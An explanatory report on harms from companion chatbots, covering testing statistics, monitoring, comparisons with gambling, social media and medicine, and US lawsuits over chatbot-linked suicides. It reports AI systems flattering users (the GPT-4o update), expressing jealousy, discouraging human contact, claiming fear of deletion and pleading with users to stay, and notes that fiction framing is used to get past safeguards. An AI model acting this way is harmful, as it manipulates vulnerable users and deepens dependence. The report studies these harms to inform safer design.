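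In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs on every new model (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5's score for emotional reliance rose from 51 per cent in August to 98 per cent in October. Language models grade this test against OpenAI's policies. When clinicians rated replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a score of 98 per cent does not mean that clinicians would approve of nearly every reply.

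The pressure to please users remained. That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### How many clean tests it takes to rule out a rare harm

A chatbot can pass every test and still fail often enough to hurt many people. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of conversations. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

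(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a harm affected 1 in 10,000 users, a chatbot with a billion users would harm 100,000 people.

Existing tests are far too small to rule out rare failures. ImpactBench has 48,540 conversations, but only six for each combination of model and behaviour. If none of the six contains a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 39 per cent. This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for such small samples. Even in a test of 30,000 conversations, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about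 1 in 6,300.

The tests must also be independent of one another and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question might all succeed or fail together, so they could provide little more information than a few dozen different questions.

Testers can save a lot of effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion. To keep the overall rate of endorsing delusions below 1 in 10,000, a chatbot must fail in fewer than one in ten of those conversations, and about 30 tests without a failure are enough to establish that. This method works only if testers know how common such conversations are and write realistic ones. It also misses harms that nobody thought to test for.

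### Monitoring after release

Knox and colleagues suggest that developers use their map of harms to decide which outcomes to monitor. The four main ways to monitor them reduce privacy to different degrees.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage classifiers | How often a known pattern occurs in millions of chats | Patterns nobody has defined, and life outside the chat | Software reads the private chats of people who have no problem |
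| User reports | New problems, sometimes within hours | People who are absorbed, ashamed or unaware of a problem | Users choose what to send, but may reveal secrets about others |
| Incident databases | Severe cases and how they developed | Cases that never become public | A lasting public record of a person's crisis |
| Outside audits | Faults the company overlooked or played down | Features and data that auditors cannot reach | None with simulated users, but high if auditors read real chats |

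User reports can be misleading when the user is happy. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The emails read like praise but were early signs of trouble. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for users in distress, which the company has since added. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share showed signs of suicidal intent.

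*Who's in Charge?* (2026) separates dependence from heavy use by instructing a classifier to count distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but not long conversations, frequent sessions or sharing vulnerable feelings.

### Detecting overreliance in conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dependence in Character.AI and Replika chats donated by 110 adults. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate it, and several people labelled each message. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the 114 conversations, and signs of AI-related harm in 10.5 per cent.

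The 63.2 per cent figure is not the share of users who are overreliant. Two behaviours, sharing details of private life and treating the AI as a real companion, made up 62 per cent of all the instances. One user, for example, treated a character as real by asking about its life as a spy. Much stronger signs were rare. There were five instances of users writing that they had no need to talk to other people, and one of a user returning compulsively. Five conversations contained 61 per cent of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

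The researchers then tested whether freely downloadable language models could detect the 14 behaviours. At least one set-up detected 12 of them satisfactorily. The two it missed, compulsive return and not needing other people, were the rarest and arguably among the most worrying.

Even the successful detectors would raise many false alarms in practice. In the tests, one message in five was a real example of the behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of messages claiming that the AI alone can meet the user's needs, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In the test, 96 per cent of its alarms would be correct. But in the donated chats, only about one user message in 800 made such a claim, so about 11 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The real result might be better, because the researchers deliberately included many confusing messages in the tests.

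Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, and matching the response to the risk. For example, a companion might mention a user's friends more often after several warning signs, and offer help from a person only if the signs grow stronger. The researchers ran their detectors on their own computers so that no outside company received the chats. A companion app could run a detector on the user's phone and send the company nothing, but the company would then learn less about how common the problem is.

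### Learning from past incidents

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI so that developers can avoid repeating it. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which also includes near misses, and AIAAIC, which also covers controversies. They can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs, because they include only incidents that someone has made public. They are more useful for learning how something went wrong, though developers must first find the relevant cases among thousands.

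*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents, using their written descriptions and eight features such as the technology, field of use and intended users. It then shows the five closest incidents, with scenarios of how something similar could happen again and suggestions for preventing it. For a digital wallet, the tool picked out an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. For the same product, a search based only on similar wording returned a dispute about training data for an image generator.

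GPT-4o rated the tool's choices above those of the wording search in 86.2 per cent of comparisons. But GPT-4o had also rated the examples used to train the tool, so the tool may partly have learned to match its ratings. In a reassuring but small check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent. Nobody has tested whether the harms that the tool suggests later occur in the products.

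Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to assess a product's risks before and after using RiskLens. They rated their second assessments higher in every respect, but the study had no comparison group, and people often improve on a second attempt. The participants' comments led the researchers to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. These additions matter for companion AI because the original version gave a match in technology almost twice as much weight as a match in intended users, yet an older, simpler toy might be a more useful comparison for a talking toy for lonely children than an office chatbot would be.

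### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check claims about a chatbot's behavior fairly well, because anyone can send it test messages and publish the replies. But they usually test it through a developer interface (API), and the consumer app may add its own instructions, filters and memories of the user, so a good result in one is weak evidence about the other.

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's estimate of how many users are unusually attached to ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has the conversations. They also cannot see which reward signals a company has changed or what its testers thought. Much of what the public knows about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's own account and from employees who talked to reporters. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that regulators often rely on companies' assessments of themselves.

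Donated chats avoid this problem on a small scale. For the data that Nguyen and colleagues used, researchers originally approached 303 Character.AI and Replika users, but only 167 agreed to donate. People with the most to hide, or the most intense attachments, may be the least willing.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for secure systems that would let outside auditors examine AI thoroughly without exposing companies' trade secrets. A similar arrangement could protect users' privacy. Auditors could write a classifier, have the company run it on a random sample of chats on its own servers, and receive only the totals. They would need a way to confirm that the sample was random, and permission to read a few hundred chats to measure the classifier's errors.

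To learn what happened to users outside the chat, auditors would still have to contact them or, with their consent, link their chats to medical records. Either would intrude on users' privacy far more than counting messages.

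## Comparisons with social media, gambling, medicines and human relationships

Researchers have studied slot machines, medicines and marriages for decades, but today's companion AI is too new for anyone to have followed its users for ten years. Comparing chatbots with these older subjects can suggest which harms to expect and which safeguards to try, but it can also mislead, because two products may look alike and work differently.

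### How to test a comparison

A comparison is worth relying on if it survives three steps:

1. Name the cause that the two things share.
2. List the differences that could stop that cause from producing the same harm, or stop the old remedy from working.
3. State a prediction about the new product that would turn out false if the comparison were wrong.

In 1998 the major American cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and to accept limits on advertising. When Meta settled a case about teenagers in August 2026, many people called it social media's "Big Tobacco moment". *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) rejects the comparison because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, collect data about users and keep changing.

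Shahid's objection doesn't undermine the shared cause, which is that a company profits from customers who find it hard to stop. But the difference could weaken the remedy, because a ban on billboards covers much the same product year after year, while a company that loses one attention-holding feature can build another. If that is right, teenagers' time on Instagram should fall when the new rules start and then gradually rise again. If it stays down, the difference mattered less than Shahid thinks.

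### The dispute over social media and teenagers

Like social media, chatbots may cause harm through design that aims to keep people using the product. State attorneys general already make this comparison. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe complaints from eight states alleging that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase engagement and build dependence.

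Researchers still disagree about what social media does to teenagers. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, present seven lines of evidence, including surveys, company documents and experiments, and call the evidence of severe and widespread harm "overwhelming". The psychologist Candice Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, writes that the panic departs from the data. Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026), in *Panic First, Evidence Later*, collect similar objections from six researchers, including that the effects are tiny and that international data don't fit Haidt's account. Their pamphlet is openly partisan, but these objections are serious.

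Part of the dispute is about how to interpret a small effect. WellBeing International's article *World Happiness Report* discusses an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would call trivial. If the effect is causal, symptoms follow a bell curve, and 10 per cent of teenagers would otherwise be depressed, then making everyone's symptoms worse by 0.09 standard deviations would raise that share to about 11.7 per cent, or 17,000 more depressed teenagers in every million. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether the effect is causal.

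Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but anxiety showed no such cycle. Folk and Dunn found a similar two-way pattern between chatbot use and emotional isolation.

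If time spent on social media causes harm, reducing it should help, but experiments have produced conflicting results. The review *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a trial in which a limit of about 30 minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depressive symptoms. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four newer experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which limits of 30 or 60 minutes did not improve mental health. The vast majority of participants exceeded their limits, so these experiments mainly tested the effect of telling people to cut down.

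A month-long British government study tested firmer limits on social media use among 13- to 17-year-olds: 15 minutes a day per platform, no use between 9 pm and 7 am, or no social media apps at all. Sleep, concentration and family life improved, according to 星島日報's *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. But the teenagers knew which restriction they had, and may have expected to feel better.

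The evidence on chatbots supports the prediction only moderately. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI became slightly less lonely, but the heaviest users benefited no more than the others.

Quitting social media can also cut people off from their peers, a problem that chatbots mostly lack. In a 2023 study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their peers stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. This weakens one argument for extending social media bans to companion apps, because a family can stop its child from using one without isolating the child from friends.

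### Three lessons from Virginia

JCOTS draws three lessons from social media policy. First, companies' voluntary commitments largely failed to prevent harm. Second, scientific evidence alone could not provide timely solutions, because products change faster than researchers can study them, which regulators call the pacing problem. Third, a lack of public data delayed action, because companies knew far more about their products than outsiders did.

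The last of these applies even more strongly to chatbots, because conversations with them are private, while researchers can at least read public posts on social media.

The lesson about science rests on a sensible argument about burden of proof. JCOTS cites a 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and key studies, which found a small negative correlation between digital technology use and adolescents' wellbeing in mostly low-quality research. Its author later helped write a report for the British government, which concluded that extreme harm to some children still justified action, just as documented injuries had justified action on other unsafe products. That is a good reason to fix the features involved in those harms, but a weaker reason to restrict features that have not been involved in any.

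The lesson about voluntary commitments is less certain. Chatbots' replies to suicidal users improved during 2025, when few laws required it, but the companies were facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so the improvement may not have been voluntary.

### What Meta agreed to

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists changes to Instagram and Facebook for under-18s. Most of these changes must stay in place for ten years. Some would transfer to companion apps much better than others.

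| Term for teenagers | What would happen in a companion app |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, with direct messages exempt | The whole product consists of messages, so copying the exemption would cancel the limit |
| No access from midnight to 6 am, with the same exemption | It could protect sleep, but without an exemption it would shut out someone in crisis at 3 am |
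| A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use | It might help, unless the companion then asks the user to stay |
| Option of a feed that is not personalised | The nearest equivalent is a companion without memory, but memory hardly affected attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues |
| Hidden counts of likes | There is no equivalent, because a private chat has no audience |

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts Meta's settlement payment at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on rivals accepting similar restrictions and payments. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states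 settle. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for Meta's arrangement, in which a company pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors.

A practical argument for common rules is that teenagers who lose one app can move to another. Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that, shortly before the ban, 75 per cent of young users planned to keep using social media, although a few of them were about to turn 16. A rule that covered only companion apps would similarly leave ChatGPT as an easy substitute.

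Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement is not evidence that Instagram harmed anyone. An independent auditor will get access to Meta's raw data, which could help resolve the scientific dispute. But according to an expert who spoke to Bansal and Hendrix, the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, which would continue the lack of public data that JCOTS complains about.

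### What a comparison with feeds leaves out

W. Bradley Knox, who led the work on harmful traits, accepts in Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions* that some of the comparison with social media still applies, but says it "misses the relational dimension of companionship". Unlike a video feed, which can keep a teenager up late but cannot react to her friendships, some chatbots reportedly overwhelm new users with affection, express jealousy or discourage relationships with people.

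This objection can be tested. If the relationship matters separately from the time spent, changing a companion's manner should change its effects even when everyone uses it for equally long. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which everyone had the same short sessions, found such an effect on attachment but not on wellbeing, so it is still unclear whether the relationship itself does lasting damage.

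A company could obey every term in Meta's settlement and still sell teenagers a jealous companion for two hours a day.

### Slot machines and replies

Slot machines pay out unpredictably, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Animals that get food after an unpredictable number of lever presses keep pressing fast, and continue long after the food stops. If a machine pays on one spin in ten, a player has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of losing ten times in a row, and the next spin is as likely to pay as the first, so there is never a natural moment to stop.

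JCOTS suggests that chatbots' varied replies reward users much as slot machines do, and that companies can strengthen the effect with daily streaks and unlockable items. The most convincing parallel is Character.AI's option to swipe for another version of a reply, since a user who finds one version in ten delightful has a reason to keep swiping. Ordinary conversation is less like gambling, because most replies are at least adequate and the user loses nothing when one is dull, whereas a gambler loses money on a losing spin.

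Researchers could test the comparison by giving one group a consistent chatbot and another group an erratic one of equal average quality. If unpredictable rewards drive use, people should return more often to the erratic chatbot and persist longer with it when both get worse. No trial of this kind seems to have been published. In the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, far more people kept playing word games than kept using the companion, which counts against the strongest version of the claim.

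Gambling is a more informative comparison for revenue. In 2020 a House of Lords committee reported that the British industry made 60 per cent of its profits from the 5 per cent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. Whether companion apps could rely as heavily on a few users depends on what they sell. If 100 users each pay a flat $10 a month, the five most attached users bring in 5 per cent of revenue. If the app sells virtual gifts, and 95 users spend $2 each while five spend $57 each, those five bring in $285 of $475, or 60 per cent. A company selling gifts in this way would lose most of its revenue if it helped its most dependent customers to stop.

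Gambling regulators and companies have also tried several ways to help people stop.

| Tool | Evidence from gambling | Closest attempt with chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exclusion, in which people bar themselves for a fixed period | In a 2020 Swedish survey, 38 per cent of those who had done so said they gambled anyway | Zhao and colleagues blocked AI services for two weeks | Slightly less loneliness, among paid volunteers |
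| Limits that users set themselves | In a trial with about 4,300 online gamblers, prompts led more people to set a deposit limit, but they lost no less money | ChatGPT lets parents set hours when a teenager cannot use it | No published trial found |
| Limits that the company imposes | They work better if people can't switch to another company | Character.AI capped under-18s' open-ended chat at two hours a day before ending it in November 2025 | Some teenagers welcomed the restrictions and others missed the help |
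| Pop-up reminders | In one study, about 1.4 per cent of long slot-machine sessions ended after an improved message, against 0.7 per cent after a plain one | ChatGPT suggests breaks in long sessions, and Gemini reminds under-18s that it is not human | No published trial found |

Britain's online self-exclusion scheme, GAMSTOP, is the most useful model for companion AI. One registration covers every licensed gambling site, and nobody can cancel it during the chosen period, so people cannot reverse the decision on impulse. Someone who deletes a companion app can reinstall it in a minute. A shared register for chatbots would be harder to design, because it would have to block companionship without blocking other uses of ChatGPT that the person may need for work.

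### Medicines without a fixed dose

Researchers test a new medicine in stages. In the United States, they typically give it first to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. They then give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In a third trial, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers also compare doses, because a harm that rises with the dose is more likely to come from the drug. After approval, the maker and the regulator keep collecting reports of side effects.

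With chatbots, as with medicines, people react differently to the same exposure, and small trials miss rare reactions. Reports collected after a medicine is approved can reveal some of these reactions, especially when the injury is otherwise unusual. In 1961 doctors in Australia and Germany linked the sedative thalidomide to severe limb malformations, which were otherwise so rare that a handful of births looked suspicious. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common in older people anyway, so the extra cases were harder to notice. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 patients found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment.

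Most harms from chatbots resemble the Vioxx case. Depression, loneliness and suicide are common without chatbots, so reports alone cannot reveal a modest increase. A delusion that repeats a chatbot's phrases is an exception, because it is distinctive enough for a clinician to notice. One of the Virginia bills examined by JCOTS proposed a 15-day deadline for reporting deaths and severe injuries linked to chatbots, the same deadline American drug companies have for serious, unexpected reactions. The difficulty of detecting increases in common harms would limit what this rule could achieve.

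Staged trials also depend on the product staying the same. If a trial takes nine months and the company updates its model every three, the results apply to a version that is three updates old. An effect that takes 18 months to appear might never show up in a trial of a single version, even if users kept the same companion through every update.

When a company changes how it makes a biological medicine, such as an antibody, drug regulators usually ask for evidence that the new version is comparable, and require new clinical trials only if doubts remain. A chatbot company could similarly run a fixed set of tests and a short randomised trial on each major update, then repeat its original, longer trial if the results moved beyond a limit set in advance. However, these checks would detect only changes somebody thought to measure, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

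Dose is harder to define for a chatbot than for a medicine. A tablet contains a fixed amount of a drug, but exposure to a chatbot includes time spent, warmth and subject matter, and the user controls much of it. The effects also do not necessarily rise steadily with dose, since attachment in the steering trial peaked at moderate warmth. Researchers could still randomise one of these factors at a time. Assigning people to hours of daily companionship would be hard to justify, but researchers could ask heavy users to cut down by different amounts and see whether larger cuts brought larger benefits.

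### Therapists and possessive partners

A companion AI that learns a user's fears can be used to help the user or to keep them attached. A therapist and a possessive partner can both become the person someone tells everything to, but the therapist has a duty to use that position for the client's benefit, while the partner uses it to keep the other person close.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code spells out much of the therapist's duty.

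| Therapist's duty | What a chatbot company could do | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep confidences, with exceptions such as serious danger | Keep chats out of advertising and training | A therapist usually knows who the client is and whom to call |
| Have no sexual relationship with a client | Bar romance from any chatbot sold for mental health support | Adults may choose a romantic companion knowingly |
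| End treatment that is not helping | Check whether heavy users are doing better, and suggest other help | Messages reveal little about life outside the chat |
| Prepare clients for an ending or interruption | Give notice before retiring a model | A therapist can arrange a handover to a colleague who knows the case |

Private therapists, like chatbot companies, earn more when clients keep coming back. The essential differences are licensing and capacity. Therapists need a licence, which they can lose, and they have only so many hours in a week, so a client who leaves makes room for another. A chatbot company can always serve one more user, and the company behind an app marketed as a friend has usually accepted none of a therapist's professional duties.

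In a 2018 analysis of 295 studies, therapy patients who had a stronger working bond with their therapist tended to improve more, with a correlation of about 0.28. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warmer chatbots did not end up healthier, which suggests that a bond with a chatbot doesn't work in the same way. The participants were not patients and the chatbots offered no treatment, so a chatbot built for therapy might do better. Still, a company shouldn't assume that attachment to its product is itself good for people.

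Possessive partners make leaving painful and outside friendships awkward. Knox and colleagues give the example of an AI companion that jealously discourages contact with other people, and they cite reports of companions that described themselves as hurt by or afraid of deletion. A controlling partner has more power, however, because they may take someone's money, follow them or threaten them, whereas a user can close the app.

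That difference seems to matter. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, people shown an imaginary app that begged them to stay became more inclined to stop using it. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may be less likely to react this way. A trial could test this by measuring whether long-term users see friends more often after their companion stops making jealous remarks. Until then, this comparison is more useful for identifying replies to forbid than for predicting how much damage they do.

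A companion chatbot also lacks a human partner's claims on the user. If a wife is hurt that her husband is always out, her feelings are a reason for him to stay in sometimes. A chatbot's hurt reply gives the user no such reason unless the program has feelings, which nobody has established. The duty of care found in human relationships still applies, because it depends on the user's vulnerability, and it falls on the company.

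### Virtual pets and robot dogs

People grew attached to machines long before machines could hold a conversation. The Tamagotchi, which Bandai launched in Japan in 1996, had a few buttons and a tiny screen. It beeped when it needed food or cleaning, and children took it to school or asked their parents to look after it. By early 1998, the owner of a pet cemetery in Cornwall had set aside a plot for dead virtual pets.

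Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO from 1999 to 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Former Sony engineers kept some of the dogs running with parts from others that were beyond repair. From 2015 a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held funerals for the donor dogs before the engineers took them apart, including one service for 114 dogs in April 2018. Owners sent letters giving the dogs' names and sharing memories of them.

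Most owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, understood what it was. In a 2003 study of 6,438 posts to an online AIBO forum, Batya Friedman and colleagues found that many members wrote about the dog's feelings or intentions, but they seldom suggested that it had rights or deserved respect. Reminding users that a companion is only a program may therefore do little to weaken their attachment.

In a 2008 trial with 38 nursing-home residents in the United States, weekly visits from AIBO, a robot dog, reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real dog.

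People can become attached to both AIBO robot dogs and chatbots because these machines respond to them and seem to need care. The experience with AIBO made it predictable that users would grieve when a company withdrew a popular chatbot, as they did over the loss of GPT-4o. The comparison fails for harms that depend on language, because a robot dog could not tell its owner that the neighbours were spying on him or help him write a suicide note.

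### Which comparison to use, and where they conflict

Each comparison is most useful for the harm whose cause it shares.

| Harm | Best comparison | What it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep and time with people | Social media | Limits that users cannot easily override, and public data | The companion's manner |
| Overspending by attached users | Gambling | Check how much revenue comes from the heaviest spenders | Harm to users who pay nothing |
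| Pressure to stay or avoid friends | Possessive partner | Forbid guilt and jealousy | The user's power to leave |
| Dangerous replies in a crisis | Therapist | Stay with the person and bring in human help | What a chatbot cannot see or do |
| Delusions, and rare or delayed injuries | Medicines | Test in stages, then compare users with similar non-users | Updates and uncontrolled doses |
| Grief when a product ends | Virtual pets and robot dogs | Plan the ending before the launch | The loss of a confidant who seemed to understand |

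Comparisons with social media and with therapy sometimes call for opposite actions. Suppose a 16-year-old reaches her two-hour limit at 11 pm, just after telling a companion that she wants to die. Under social media rules, the app would close, but a therapist would stay with her. The therapist's duty should take priority, because losing an hour's sleep matters much less than being left alone. But a companion that stays open for anyone in distress gives a lonely teenager a reason to sound distressed. A sensible design would suspend the limit, drop the companion's character and use the extra time only to get her to a person who can help.

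Experience with medicines and robot dogs supports different ways of withdrawing a dangerous product. Merck stopped selling Vioxx on the day it announced the problem, and a gradual withdrawal would have caused more heart attacks. But abruptly removing a companion can hurt the people most attached to it, who may also be those it was harming. If a model is encouraging suicide, the company should switch it off at once and offer its users human support. If the model flatters people, the company can usually give a few weeks' notice, provided that it keeps new users from becoming attached in the same way in the meantime.

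## Foreseeable harm in law

American families who blame a chatbot for a death mostly rely on negligence and product liability law. Both depend partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. But a company can foresee a harm and still not be liable, because the family also has to prove what caused the injury.

### Negligence

Suppose a companion app continues a romance after a user writes that he wants to die, and he takes an overdose that damages his liver. To win a negligence case, he has to prove four things:

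1. The company had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people like him.
2. It broke that duty, because a careful company would have made the companion drop its character and offer help.
3. This failure caused the overdose.
4. He suffered damage that the law compensates, in this case to his liver.

Foreseeability can matter to the first three. In deciding whether the company had a duty, a court may ask whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable. In deciding whether the company was careless, it may ask how likely the harm looked beforehand. It may also ask whether the overdose was a foreseeable result of the company's failure or a freak consequence.

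In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. If a crisis check costs $1 million a year and has a 25 per cent chance of preventing a death each year, and a death counts as a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $2.5 million. That is more than the check costs, so leaving it out would be careless. Courts use the formula more as a guide than as a calculation, and B should include the annoyance to users whom the check interrupts by mistake.

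The fourth requirement excludes many harms that researchers study. American courts usually restrict compensation for emotional harm without physical injury, so someone who lost friends or grew dependent on a chatbot would have a much weaker claim than the man with the damaged liver.

### Defective products

Product liability concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of its maker. A product can be defective because it was badly made, has an unsafe design, or lacks an adequate warning. In many states, a maker that took care is still liable if its product is defective.

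Many courts call a product's design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Knox and colleagues' definition of harm includes a similar comparison, between the companion and a more responsibly designed one. Other courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary customer would expect.

A customer's misuse of a product can defeat a claim, but usually only if the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI has argued in its defence that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. That misuse was probably foreseeable, because teenagers often ignore terms of use and presenting a request as fiction is a well-known way to get around a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable precautions against the misuse.

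### Foreseeable in general, unproved in one case

Courts distinguish general causation, meaning that a product can cause a type of injury, from specific causation, meaning that it caused the claimant's injury. The claimant in a civil case has to show that specific causation is more likely than not.

Suppose a design flaw raises the suicide rate among a chatbot's million users from 14 to 17.5 per 100,000 a year. There would be 175 deaths instead of 140, so the flaw would have caused 35. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that it caused any particular death is

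35 / 175 = 20%

Every family would lose its case, even though the company had caused 35 deaths. More generally, if the flaw multiplies the risk by R, the chance that it caused a particular death is (R − 1) / R, which exceeds 50 per cent only if the flaw more than doubles the risk.

Families therefore need evidence about the individual, such as a chat log in which the chatbot talked the person out of seeking help. Their case would be weaker if the log showed that the chatbot repeatedly urged the person to seek help.

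### Suicide as an intervening act

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between another person's earlier carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person who died, as a hospital or prison does, or had caused a mental state in which that person could not control the impulse to commit suicide.

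A California appeal court set out a version of this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). If the defendant was only careless, and the person could still understand and resist the impulse to suicide, the suicide breaks the chain of causation. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Few people would accuse a chatbot company of intending distress, so families in California may have to argue about how much control the person still had.

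Plaintiffs also have to deal with *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot company could compare itself to those pastors. The comparison works fairly well if the chatbot failed to mention a helpline, but poorly if it gave someone information about suicide methods or advised them to hide their distress.

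### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia sued several companies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and they asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway ruled on that request in May 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). At that stage a court assumes the factual allegations are true and considers only whether they could support a claim, so the order did not decide what had happened or who was responsible.

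The companies argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore not subject to product liability. American courts rarely treat words and ideas as products. For example, they have distinguished a video game's story from the disc that carries it. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as failing to confirm users' ages, and not from the ideas the characters expressed. In the judge's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, presents the central issue as whether the language model itself is defective. Conway's product ruling was narrower because it concerned the app's design.

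The companies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the companies could defend their users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The companies had compared Character.AI to video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas, but Conway wanted them to explain how a language model's output communicates ideas. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI.

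Judge Conway noted that Florida law does not normally make someone liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody or control of that person, and Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others, if they are in a position to control that risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the companies knew of the dangers, which was enough for the claim to continue. Conway did not decide whether the suicide broke the chain of causation.

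Conway also allowed claims for failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, and a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's maker. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother. The ruling left open whether the court had authority over Character.AI's two founders.

FIRE, a free-speech group, says in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The group considers Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

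### Where the lawsuits stand

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death, delusions or dependence. The nearest thing to a precedent is a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 because a chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. But Air Canada is not a chatbot company, and the harm was financial.

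| Case | Main claim | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI's maker and Google | Defective product and negligence | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine against OpenAI | Defective product and negligence | Continuing in San Francisco |
| Gavalas against Google | Gemini encouraged a suicide | Google has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Kentucky against Character.AI's maker | Deceptive and unsafe product for children | Filed in January 2026; the company is now bankrupt |
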